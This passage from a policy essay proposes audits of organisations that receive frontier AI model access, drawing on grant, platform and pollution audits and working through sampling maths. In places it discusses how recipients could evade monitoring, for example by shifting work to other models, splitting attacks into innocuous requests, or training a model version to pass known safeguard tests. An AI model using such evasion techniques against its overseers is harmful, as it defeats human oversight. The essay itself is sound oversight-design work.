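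In AI, the closest matches to a pass-through entity are a cloud platform that resells a model and a security firm that builds one into a product for clients. Each already chooses its customers and has a contract with them, so it could assess them before granting access and monitor them afterwards.

### Twenty-seven months

The table follows an improper payment made on the first day of a financial year, assuming that everyone acts on the last permitted day.

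| Event | Date | Months since the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Improper payment | 1 January 2027 | 0 |
| Financial year ends | 31 December 2027 | 12 |
| Audit due at the Clearinghouse | 30 September 2028 | 21 |
| Funder's decision due | End of March 2029 | 27 |

The organisation must submit the audit report within nine months of the end of the year, or within 30 days of receiving it from the auditor if that is sooner. If the auditor finishes three months after the year ends, the decision on a payment made on the first day of the year is due about 22 months after the payment. For a payment made on the last day of the year, the decision is due at most 15 months after the payment.

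The wait can also exceed 27 months. The funder's six months start only when the Clearinghouse accepts the report, and the federal agency that oversees the audit can extend the nine-month deadline if meeting it would place an undue burden on the organisation. A few governments and nonprofits with old exemptions are audited every two years, which raises the 27 months to 39. All these figures apply only if the auditor tested the right programme and noticed the payment. However, the organisation is supposed to start fixing problems as soon as it receives the audit report, without waiting for the funder.

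These deadlines may change. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which writes the rules, proposed a broad rewrite in May 2026. It would let an agency end an award whenever the agency decides that doing so is in its own interest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). A budget law signed on 2 September barred OMB from finishing the rewrite before 11 December, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). OMB was still arranging consultations with tribal governments in November, as Legal 500's *Tribes* (2026) reported. The accounting firm Pease Bell (2026) expects the rewrite to refine the audit rules but keep the $1 million threshold.

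A wait of up to 27 months for a decision about misuse is far too slow for AI access. If an audit year had begun when Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, a decision about misuse that day could have come as late as July 2028. Anthropic merged Glasswing into another programme after six months.

### An experiment on 608 village roads

Slow audits could still be worth having if the prospect of one makes people behave better. There is good evidence on this from Indonesia, where *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 villages that were each about to surface a road with public money. Normally, the government's audit agency had about a 4% chance of auditing a village's project. In randomly chosen subdistricts, officials told villages before building began that an audit was certain. The auditors would read out their results at a public village meeting.

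Olken measured theft by sending engineers to dig ten holes in each finished road and estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked about local prices and wages, and Olken compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village claimed to have spent. Some material always blows away or sinks, so the team also built four short test roads to learn how much is lost without theft.

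About 28% of the reported spending on the road was missing in villages with the usual chance of an audit, compared with about 19% in villages that expected one. Depending on the statistical method, the estimated reduction ranged from about 5 to 9 percentage points, and Olken settled on about 8. The lowest estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits, and villages that had already been through an earlier audit did not differ significantly from those still waiting for their first. So the threat of an audit seems to have reduced the theft more than the audits themselves did.

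Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the money was missing. The auditors reported at least one problem in 90% of the villages, but most of the problems were in the paperwork. Half of the villages had not kept the daily spending ledger properly, and 38% had not followed the purchasing rules. One village had no receipt for 300 sacks of cement. A missing receipt may be suspicious, but it doesn't prove that anyone stole the cement, so village officials had little reason to fear prosecution.

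Some officials also seem to have switched to favouritism in hiring. The auditors inspected the accounts and the road, but not who got the jobs. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, and relatives of village officials 8 points more likely, when only about 30% of households had such work. Olken notes that officials facing an audit may simply have wanted workers they could trust. But relatives of village officials were also more likely to be in the better-paid jobs, which suggests favouritism.

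A recipient of a frontier model could respond in the same way. If it knows that an auditor will check its logs with one provider, it can move questionable work to another provider's model or to an open-weight model on its own machines. An audit limited to one provider's model would then show an improvement while the misuse continued elsewhere. To catch this, the auditor would need a list of all the models the recipient uses.

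Penalties also mattered. Olken estimated that audits cut missing spending to about 6% where the village head faced re-election within two years. To test whether villagers could do the monitoring themselves, Olken also handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40%, and less of the wage money went missing, but the invitations had no measurable effect on missing spending for materials, which made up most of the road's cost. Villagers seem to have guarded their own pay more closely than the quality of the road. A security firm's clients would probably also be quicker to report misuse that hurt them than misuse that hurt strangers.

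### How good are the audits?

Olken checked the Indonesian auditors' reports against the engineers', and the two broadly agreed. American audits fared worse when federal inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of government agencies, reviewed a random sample. The *Report on National Single Audit Sampling Project* (2007), from the President's Council on Integrity and Efficiency, covers 208 audits drawn from more than 38,000 that organisations submitted in the year to March 2004. The reviewers examined the auditors' files and sorted the audits into three grades.

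| Federal spending of the audited organisation | Acceptable | Limited reliability | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million or more | 63.5% | 12.5% | 24.0% |
| $500,000 to $50 million | 48.2% | 16.1% | 35.7% |
| All audits (estimate) | 48.6% | 16.0% | 35.5% |

In nearly 60% of audits, the files contained no evidence that the auditor had tested compliance with at least some of the rules. Some of those auditors may have done the tests without recording them, but the funder could not tell. In 16 of the 208 audits, the report wrongly listed a programme as fully audited. The reviewers thought these errors were unintentional, but a funder who read the report would have relied on an unsupported opinion.

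The accounting profession viewed the results more favourably. Speaking for the state boards that license accountants, Costello (2007) pointed out in *David Costello Statement, 10/25/07* that acceptable audits covered 92.9% of the federal money in the sample. But the reviewers had deliberately sampled a much bigger share of the large audits, which tend to be better. Organisations with large audits spent about five times as much federal money as all the others combined, and weighting the two groups accordingly lowers the figure to roughly 87%.

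Judging audit quality by the share of spending that acceptable audits cover is reasonable for grants, since a bad audit of a small grant puts little money at risk. Spending is a poor guide to the risk from AI access, so the share of audits that are acceptable matters more there. Only about half of the Single Audits were acceptable.

These figures are more than twenty years old, and audits may have improved since. GAO's *Single Audit Quality* said in 2007 that the quality of single audits had been a concern since Congress passed the Single Audit Act in 1984. Two years later, GAO found that no one in government was responsible for monitoring how well agencies carried out the audit rules. Today's rules require each agency to name a senior official who is accountable for this, and provide for government-wide reviews of audit quality at intervals that OMB sets. In 2024, GAO was still recommending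 improvements to the Clearinghouse to make its data more useful for overseeing awards.

### EcoHealth Alliance

The EcoHealth Alliance case shows how oversight can fail along a chain of organisations. EcoHealth, a New York nonprofit, studied viruses that spread from animals to people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded it, and EcoHealth passed part of the money to laboratories abroad, including the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. In January 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, reported on three awards worth about $8 million, of which EcoHealth had passed $1.8 million to eight subrecipients.

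Because NIH knew that some of the work carried risks, it had attached a special condition. If an altered virus grew more than ten times as much as its parent virus, EcoHealth had to stop the experiments and tell NIH immediately. EcoHealth's fifth-year progress report, due in September 2019, included results that NIH later judged to have met that condition. EcoHealth submitted the report in August 2021. EcoHealth said that NIH's online system had locked it out, and it disputed that the results had triggered the condition. But NIH had not asked for the missing report until nearly two years after it was due.

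NIH then asked for the Wuhan institute's original laboratory notebooks and electronic files. EcoHealth didn't have them and asked the institute for them, but the institute never handed them over. The terms of the award gave EcoHealth a right to see its subrecipient's records, but it had little means of enforcing that right against an institute in another country.

The inspector general blamed both NIH and EcoHealth. NIH had given little guidance on how to meet the special condition, failed to follow up on the late report, and improperly terminated one of the grants in 2020. EcoHealth had reported late, could not obtain the scientific records, and had charged the government $89,171 in costs that the rules did not allow. NIH has said that the viruses studied under the grant were too distantly related to the virus behind Covid-19 to have been its source.

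The disallowed costs came to about 1% of the money, and the government could demand them back. NIH most needed to know how fast a virus had grown, which no financial audit would have uncovered. That information was in a technical report that the grant terms already required on a fixed date. A computer can easily detect an overdue report, so NIH could have had an automatic warning the day after the deadline.

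The penalties came much later. In September 2023, the department barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years. It suspended EcoHealth in May 2024, and in January 2025, more than five years after the report was due, it barred EcoHealth for five years.

### Kids Company

Kids Company, a London charity for vulnerable children, had received at least £46 million of public money by the time it closed in August 2015. The National Audit Office, which audits the British government for Parliament, examined the funding that October. Officials had repeatedly raised concerns about the charity's finances since 2002, but the government kept funding it. Each time a grant was about to end, the charity lobbied for another. If officials resisted, it warned ministers and the press that it would have to cut jobs and services, and the government then gave it more money. Officials relied heavily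 on the charity's own assessments to judge how well it was doing.

In June 2015 the most senior official at the Cabinet Office advised against giving a charity a further £3 million grant. Two ministers overruled the advice with a formal written instruction. The charity received the money on 30 July and closed on 5 August.

The collapse alone doesn't prove that the ministers were wrong. Allegations of abuse at the charity became public on the day the money arrived, and the police later found no grounds for charges. In 2021 a High Court judge refused to disqualify the charity's founder and trustees from running companies, and thought the charity might well have survived without the allegations. But in 2022 the Charity Commission found mismanagement, including repeated late payments to creditors.

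The case does show how hard it is to cut off an organisation that vulnerable people depend on. An AI provider would face similar pressure if a hospital group broke its reporting duties but used the model to find flaws in its own network, since ending access could leave patients less safe. The access agreement could reduce this pressure by naming a replacement in advance, such as an approved security firm, to take over the work.

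### What carries over to model access

The Single Audit's rotation rule is worth copying. In the tiered scheme sketched earlier, each of the 1,500 recipients in the bottom group had only about a 14% chance of being checked over three years. Checking each of them once every three years would mean 500 checks a year. At $10,000 each, these would cost $5 million, compared with $0.75 million for the random checks. The cost of the whole scheme would rise from about $33 million to $37 million. Recipients would know when a fixed rotation would not reach them, so the overseer should keep some random checks as well.

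Several overseers could save work by sharing one audit. Federal agencies must rely on a Single Audit where it meets their needs, and an agency that wants extra audit work has to pay for it. A bank that uses models from both Anthropic and OpenAI could have one audit that both companies accept. The companies would first have to agree on what the auditor tests. They would also need to limit what each learns about the bank's use of the other's models, though the auditor should see all of that use.

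An overseer of AI organisations could adopt numbered findings, each with a named person and a completion date, almost unchanged, but it should leave out the rule that lets old findings lapse. If a recipient gave its contractors access without permission and the provider did nothing about it for two years, the finding should go to someone more senior at the provider.

Pass-through duties carry over only in part. A cloud platform or security firm can assess and monitor its clients, but EcoHealth's experience suggests that a right to ask for records is too weak, especially across borders. It would be safer to make clients hand over copies of their records regularly, such as monthly, and to suspend access automatically if a copy doesn't arrive. The platform or firm would then already hold most of the evidence when a dispute began. This works for hosted access, which can be suspended, but hardly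 at all for a client with its own copy of the weights.

The evidence on grants applies only partly to AI, because the Single Audit covers governments and nonprofits, whereas many recipients of frontier models are companies. A company may have stronger commercial reasons to keep its records private, and it doesn't depend on public grants that a funder can withhold.

The biggest difference between auditing grants and auditing model use is that a funder knows how much it paid out and the recipient has to account for all of it, so stolen money must show up somewhere as a false or inflated expense. That is how Olken could find theft by digging holes in roads and comparing the materials in them with the reported spending. A hosted provider can count the tokens each recipient used and ask the recipient to assign them to projects, which would expose a large amount of unexplained use. But planning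 one attack might take so few tokens that they would go unnoticed in a legitimate project's total. When the recipient runs the model on its own servers, the provider has no total to compare with.

Misspent money can also be paid back. If a charity spends $50,000 on something the rules forbid, the funder can demand it back two years later and recover most of its loss. Repayment can't undo the damage if a recipient leaks a list of unpatched flaws, or if someone uses the recipient's account to break into a hospital. A 27-month wait costs a grant-maker some interest and some money it can no longer collect, but it could leave an AI provider's customer free to repeat the misuse for more than two years.

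## What an audited statement of model use could prove

A token count gives little information about how people used a model, so a useful statement must consist of entries that an outsider can check against other records.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what companies that build frontier models should report. Much of this is information that a recipient doesn't have, such as how the provider trained the model. But the list also includes near misses and failures of a company's own safety procedures, and a recipient should report both in its statement.

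### A draft statement, entry by entry

A hypothetical security firm might submit the statement below. A session is one continuous exchange with the model. Automated scanning tools start most of the firm's sessions.

> Statement of model use, 1 January to 31 December 2027
>
> 1. Accounts: we had 64, held by the 61 people in Annex A and three automated scanning tools.
> 2. Volume: we ran 1 million sessions and used 80 billion tokens, assigned to the 212 projects in Annex B.
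> 3. Models: we used two hosted models, in the versions and on the dates listed in Annex C. We hold no weights.
> 4. Fine-tuning: we did three runs. Annex D gives the data source and purpose of each.
> 5. Tests: we ran the provider's safeguard tests on all three fine-tuned versions before anyone used them. Annex D gives the scores.
> 6. Onward users: 38 clients received findings that our staff had reviewed. No client could prompt the models.
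> 7. Incidents: we had two, and one near miss. Annex E describes them and how we searched for others.
> 8. Controls: the system blocked every security test until the owner's written permission was on file. It also logged every session, except during nine hours on 14 March.

The best evidence for any entry in the statement is a record kept by someone with no reason to help the firm. For accounts, the auditor can get the provider's list and compare it with the firm's payroll, which would expose an account still active after its holder had left. A shared login is harder to prove, but a log that shows one account in use 22 hours a day, or from two cities within ten minutes, needs explaining. If an approved user lets a colleague use their logged-in computer, there may be no trace.

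If the firm uses a hosted model, the auditor can get the total number of tokens from the provider's bill, but the firm can still assign tokens to the wrong project. The auditor can compare each project's tokens with the hours the firm charged the client and ask, for example, why a two-day review used as many tokens as a six-month one. If the firm runs the model on its own servers, the auditor has to estimate the total from chip activity records, which the firm also keeps.

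For hosted models, the provider knows which versions the firm used and when. If the firm holds the weights itself, the auditor can compute a fingerprint of each model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the fingerprint of the licensed copy. The auditor can then detect an altered model under an old name, but not a copy on a machine that the firm has left off its inventory.

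For each fine-tuning run, the auditor can examine the training log, the data file and the request describing its purpose. They can also repeat a run with the declared data and compare the result with the original model. Training involves some randomness, so the test scores won't match exactly, but a large gap would suggest that the firm used other data. A few harmful training examples might not affect ordinary test scores, so the comparison should include the safeguard tests.

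The firm should have tested each version before anyone used it, and the tested file's fingerprint should match that of the version in use. An auditor can rerun the tests and add questions the firm has never seen. A version trained to pass the known questions would probably do much worse on the new ones.

The auditor can check onward users by writing directly to a sample of clients and asking what they received. If a client describes typing questions into the model, entry 6 is false. The auditor may also find clients missing from the list by checking invoices.

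Incidents are the hardest entry in the statement to check. Helpdesk tickets, lawyers' letters, insurance claims and alerts from the provider can expose an omission, such as a ticket about a scan of the wrong company's network that the statement doesn't mention. But an incident that nobody noticed leaves no such record, so the statement's description of how the organisation searched for incidents matters as much as the number it reports.

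Controls are easier to check, since the auditor can try to get past them by logging in with a closed account or starting a test without permission. If someone switched a control off in August and back on in December, the system's settings history may also show it.

Before the audit, the overseer should decide how large an error has to be to affect the auditor's conclusion. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (European Commission, 2024), which covers audits of large online platforms, calls this the materiality threshold. For the security firm, assigning 1% of tokens to the wrong project would hardly matter, but one unauthorised test of a hospital network would. The regulation's definition of a misstatement is broad enough to include a misleading test environment, and an AI contract should adopt that definition. Otherwise a firm could show the auditor a compliant system while using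 a different one.

### Controls that exist, controls that worked, and misuse that didn't happen

If a firm claims to have a control that blocks a security test until written permission is on file, an auditor can fairly easily prove that the control exists. If the firm also claims that the control worked all year, or that nobody seriously misused the model, the auditor can offer weaker proof of the first claim and almost none of the second.

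To show that the control exists, the auditor tries to start a test without permission and checks that the system blocks it. This is strong evidence that the control was working at the time, but not that it was on before then, because the firm could have switched it on that morning.

To show that it worked all year, the auditor can draw tests from every month, check that each permission predates its test, and read the history of the settings. This evidence is weaker because it depends on records the firm made before the auditor arrived, and there is none for the nine hours when logging failed. A careful auditor would also ask who could have edited the records.

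Misuse can occur even if every control works. An employee with permission to test a hospital's network could find twelve flaws, report eleven and sell the twelfth. The permission would be on file, and the session would look like the work the hospital paid for. A clean audit is therefore evidence against misuse only to the extent that the audit was likely to detect it.

The auditor should therefore give separate conclusions, which might read as follows.

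> The control was in place on 14 January 2028. In our opinion, the control operated throughout 2027, except on 14 March, when we could not test it for nine hours. We read 3,100 of the 1 million sessions and found no serious misuse. We give no opinion on the sessions we did not read.

A single opinion that the firm "complied in all material respects" would hide these differences, and a provider might take it as proof that nobody had misused the model.

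### Why 299 records can be enough, or almost useless

Suppose the firm ran 12,000 security tests during the year. The auditor picks 299 at random and finds a valid permission for every one. If 1% of all the tests had lacked a valid permission, each pick would have had a 99% chance of having one. The chance of finding one for all 299 would have been 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%, and lower still if more tests had lacked one. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the tests lacked a valid permission.

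The number 299 comes from solving 0.99ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, and rounding up. If the sample contains one fault, the auditor needs 473 records to make the same claim. The total number of records hardly matters if it is large, so 299 is enough for 12,000 tests or 12 million. But the auditor must choose the records from a complete list, because sampling cannot detect faulty records that the firm has already deleted.

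An audited statement of model use works well for routine duties. Faults such as late reports and missing permissions tend to recur, and an overseer can tolerate a few, so it is useful to know that the fault rate is below 1%.

Suppose that the log of 1 million sessions contains ten in which someone used the model for a serious attack. If the auditor reads a randomly chosen fraction f of the log, they miss each bad session with probability 1 − f, and all ten with probability about (1 − f)¹⁰. For a 95% chance of catching at least one, this must equal 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.259. The auditor must therefore read about 26% of the log. The table gives the figures for other numbers of bad sessions.

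| Bad sessions in 1 million | Sessions to read for a 95% chance of catching at least one | Share of the log |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 299 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | about 3,000 | 0.3% |
| 100 | about 29,500 | 3% |
| 10 | about 259,000 | 26% |
| 1 | 950,000 | 95% |

At five minutes a session, one person would need about 25 hours to read 299 sessions and about twelve years to read 259,000. Both estimates assume that the reader recognises every bad session. A reader who recognises only half of them would need to read 52% of the log.

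Under the EU's platform rules, auditors consider three risks: that a breach occurs, that the company's own controls miss it, and that the auditor misses it. Financial auditors often multiply such risks. If there is a 2% chance that someone at the firm commits the ten attacks and a 50% chance that the firm's controls miss them, the chance of undetected attacks before the audit is 1%. A random sample of 299 sessions has a 99.7% chance of missing all ten, so the audit reduces the overall chance to 0.997%.

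If an auditor finds nothing wrong in a random sample of 299 sessions, there could still be thousands of bad sessions outside it. An overseer may be able to tolerate a 1% rate of late paperwork, but not even one attack in a million sessions. The fewer bad acts an overseer can tolerate, the closer the random sample must come to including every session.

Auditors can do better by choosing sessions according to risk. They might start with sessions in which the model refused a request, sessions that name a target outside the agreed scope, and projects for which no client ever paid. Suppose software uses these signs to pick out 10,000 of the million sessions, and these include eight of the ten attacks. The auditor then needs to read only about 3,100 sessions for a 95% chance of catching at least one attack, which takes about six and a half weeks instead of twelve years. Software can also select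 sessions continuously between audits.

The gain depends on whether the signs pick out the attack. If the attacker splits the work into ordinary-looking requests within an approved project, the 10,000 selected sessions may include none of the ten. A small random sample of the other 990,000 would probably miss them too, because they are so rare. To test the selection, the auditor could have a specialist add twenty staged attacks to the log without telling the people who run the software, then count how many the software selects. This only tests the software against attacks the specialist thought of. The auditor should also keep the exact signs secret, or employees will learn to avoid them.

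### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit of an AI company justifies. At the lower levels the auditor relies more on what the company says, and at the higher levels the auditor increasingly allows for the possibility that the company is lying. The paper also gives cost figures, "with very high uncertainty".

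| Level | Time and estimated cost | What the auditor gets | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Use of the model with its filters on or off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
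| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some access to the model's internals; samples of training and testing logs; incident records; staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good test results | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
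| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; surprise inspections; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading detection |

An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could also confirm that the company's own tests gave the results it reported. At both levels, auditors are more likely to find mistakes than fraud.

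Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be achievable by the middle of that year, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 with enough investment. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from demand for audits, which is a reason for some caution about the recommendations. But Brundage and colleagues are candid about what each level would miss.

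The levels are meant for companies that build frontier models, so an overseer of recipients would have to adapt them. An AAL-1 auditor spends much of the time testing what the model can do. When a recipient uses an unmodified hosted model, the provider has already done this testing, and the auditor needs to find out what people did with the model. Even the cheapest audit of a recipient should therefore include usage logs, which the AAL-1 description omits. Testing the model itself becomes worthwhile once the recipient has fine-tuned it or built new tools around it.

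Compute accounting means tracking a company's computing power to detect undisclosed training. It is difficult when a developer owns its machines, and Brundage and colleagues associate it mostly with the higher assurance levels. When a recipient uses a hosted model, the provider's token count serves much of the same purpose and takes almost no effort. An auditor can therefore be far surer that a bank hasn't hidden some of its use of a hosted Claude model than that a developer hasn't hidden a training run. However, the count doesn't cover the bank's use of other companies' models, and a recipient that holds model weights is about as hard to check as a developer.

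The auditor may also need access that only the provider can grant, such as to the model's internals or a version without filters. The provider, recipient and auditor would then need an agreement that protects the provider's secrets from the recipient and the recipient's client files from the provider.

The audit's scope also has to be narrower. At AAL-3, the auditor can in principle examine everything the company does. This is reasonable for a company whose main business is building AI, but a hospital group is unlikely to open every ward and personnel file just because its security team uses Claude. The auditor could instead examine the people, machines and contracts connected with the model, plus the group's spending on any other AI model.

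Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change. This is harder for a recipient to manage, because the provider can replace the model overnight. The opinion should therefore list the events that end it, such as a new model version, a logging failure, or the addition of a tool that gives the model control of live systems. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. If the security firm won't produce its permissions for June, the auditor should treat the control as having failed that month.

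At these prices, the tiered scheme sketched earlier seems to budget too little. It allowed $20 million for full audits of the 100 riskiest recipients, but those audits would cost $30 million at the bottom of the AAL-1 range and at least $100 million at AAL-2. Recipients that don't train models might cost less to audit, but nobody has published a price for an audit of the kind described here.

### What audits of online platforms have found

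The closest large-scale trial of such audits is under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the report. For each duty, the auditor must conclude "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and the rules require a "high but not absolute" level of confidence. Companies must give the auditor access to their data, staff and premises, and the auditor must justify in the report the size of any sample used.

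The first audit reports under the Digital Services Act (DSA) appeared in late 2024. According to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*, auditors tested 19 services against 178 obligations. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that 72% of the conclusions on individual obligations were positive, 17% positive with comments and 11% negative, yet 84% of the services got a negative overall opinion. KPMG has elsewhere put the number at 18 of the 19, apparently by including two services on which the auditors gave no overall opinion. One failed obligation was generally enough for a negative overall opinion, so these opinions did little to show which services were worst. A provider with 2,000 recipients would likewise learn more from a conclusion on each entry than from one grade.

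In the second round, 79% of conclusions were positive and 6% negative. Companies may well have improved, though the second round also included services new to the audits. Deloitte and KPMG both conduct DSA audits, which gives them a reason to present the system as working.

Auditors found the most breaches where the duty was concrete. In the second round, 43% of reports were negative on the duty to tell people promptly what was decided about content they had reported and how to appeal. An auditor can check this by comparing dates and reading the messages. No report was negative on the duties about recommender systems, the software that chooses what users see. The platforms may have complied, but the evidence on how auditors tested those systems is not reassuring.

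*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) compared the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. All four platforms had to let users change how the recommender system worked. On Facebook and Instagram, the accounting firm EY confirmed that the option was available and easy to reach. On YouTube, EY looked at recommendations before and after changing the settings, but gave no measure of how much the recommendations changed. KPMG reported that it could not get enough evidence to tell whether TikTok's options had worked throughout the audit period.

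TikTok received the worse conclusion, although KPMG had asked the hardest question and been the most open about the limits of its answer. EY's check on Facebook showed that a control existed, whereas KPMG tried to establish that one had worked all year. The grades alone don't show this difference. Solarova and colleagues saw only the public versions of the reports, so the confidential annexes may contain better tests. They recommend that auditors simulate users and watch how the platform responds. An auditor of the security firm could similarly pose as an employee and ask for a scan of a system that the firm has no permission to test.

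Many auditors also let companies define the terms they were audited against. The law bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows with reasonable certainty that a user is a minor, and for Meta's platforms this came to mean the user's stated age. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found no case in the Facebook report where EY had given its own interpretation of the law or called Meta's definition inadequate. EY's agreement with Meta excluded legal interpretation. The rules contributed to this, since they tell auditors to base their criteria on the company's own benchmarks. An access contract that defines its own terms, as the sample clauses do, avoids the problem.

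Auditors were most cautious about the broad duty to assess and reduce risks to society. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that most auditors had checked whether the company followed a documented process. At least three advised clients to write clearer policies on when a new feature needs a risk assessment, but did not say whether any feature already launched had needed one. An auditor of a recipient could make the same mistake by confirming that the firm has a procedure for approving fine-tuning without checking whether it should have approved a particular run.

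X's auditor, the consultancy FTI Consulting, was more demanding and gave the only negative conclusions on the risk duties. X had claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but failed to produce it. Holznagel thinks FTI's approach helped it find more breaches, but accepts that X may have complied less than others.

Where the Commission was already investigating a company, many auditors gave no conclusion. Facebook's first report left out 14 provisions for this reason. The auditors argued that the Commission might hold evidence they had not seen. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that the practice continued in the third round. Deloitte excluded seven risks from its audit of the online shop Shein, and KPMG did not judge TikTok's measures to protect minors. FTI again gave firmer answers. The marketplace AliExpress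 had rated its fraud risk as "very low", but FTI concluded that it had not shown its measures against illegal and counterfeit goods to be effective enough.

The Commission has been more positive about the audits. In *Facebook, TikTok, YouTube were diligently audited under EU digital rulebook, official says*, Bertuzzi (2024) reported that a Commission official considered the first round largely a success and saw many companies already correcting themselves. That is plausible for duties such as prompt notices, where the auditor can tell a company exactly what to fix.

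The auditors' worry about evidence they haven't seen is reasonable and may justify withholding an opinion, but not skipping the tests. An access contract could require the auditor to finish the tests and report the results to the provider even while the provider or a public authority is investigating the recipient. An auditor who gave no opinion on the security firm's permissions would then still have to report that, say, 14 of the 299 were missing.

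## Choosing, paying and checking the auditor

In most audits, the audited organisation picks the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else next time. This is how US grant recipients buy Single Audits and online platforms buy DSA audits. An auditor who reports that 14 of a firm's 299 sampled permissions are missing may lose the firm as a client. Auditors who want to be hired again therefore have a reason to call problems minor or not to look for them.

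Auditors' concern for their reputations, the usual answer to worries about leniency, may not be a sufficient safeguard when their failures can go unnoticed. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed because it had signed off on Enron's books. Enron's bankruptcy exposed Andersen's failure, but if a recipient quietly misuses a model, there may be no such event to damage a lenient auditor's reputation.

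An access contract therefore has to settle six matters. In the table, "working papers" means the auditor's own record of each test and its result.

| Decision | Usual practice | What can go wrong | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the auditor | The recipient | It picks a lenient firm | A random draw from an approved list |
| Who pays | The recipient, at a negotiated price | The fee is too low for proper tests | A flat fee from a shared fund |
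| How long the term lasts | One year, renewable | The auditor needs to please the recipient to be renewed | A fixed term that nobody can extend or cut short |
| Who sees the working papers | The auditor | Nobody can tell whether the tests took place | The overseer and the re-checker |
| Who re-checks the audit | Nobody, or occasional reviewers | False reports go unnoticed | A separate team that repeats a random sample |
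| What skill and clearance the auditor needs | Accounting qualifications | The auditor can't recognise an attack, or leaks a flaw | A mixed team that has passed security vetting |

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these choices comes from industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a certified auditor every year. The auditor visited three times a year, measured the plant's pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

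The scheme required audit teams to renew their certification every two years and barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could also strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. But regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. A plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), and the average price was about 24,000 rupees. A thorough audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees, according to Duflo and colleagues' 2012 draft. Some auditors were therefore probably not taking all the readings they reported. Many of the best-regarded auditors said they had cut back or closed their audit business to concentrate on consulting.

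The experiment covered all 473 plants that needed these audits in two industrial regions. According to J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials, 240 stayed in the old system. The researchers changed four things for the other 233.

1. They drew an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the result.
2. They paid the auditor from a central fund. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, which covered the measurements and left a modest profit.
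3. Technical staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants at the same spots. The auditors knew the odds of a re-check but not the dates.
4. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings matched the re-checks.

The researchers also re-checked a random sample of plants still under the old system. About 29% of the auditors' readings there falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, perhaps because passing by a wide margin would have attracted more attention.

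Under the new rules, false passes fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

Plants in the reformed group then polluted less. In a separate survey of all the plants, about six months after the last audit visit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most harshly. The plants presumably expected the regulator to act on an honest report. If a provider ignored bad reports about its customers, better auditors would probably change much less.

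Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They have weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped. They also caution that the results may not apply in other sectors. False reports did not disappear under the new rules, and in the 2012 draft, auditors were still more likely to report a false pass for pollutants that carried heavier penalties. The regulator later adopted random assignment and fixed fees, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

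### Which parts an overseer could copy

A provider could copy random assignment with a few lines in the access contract.

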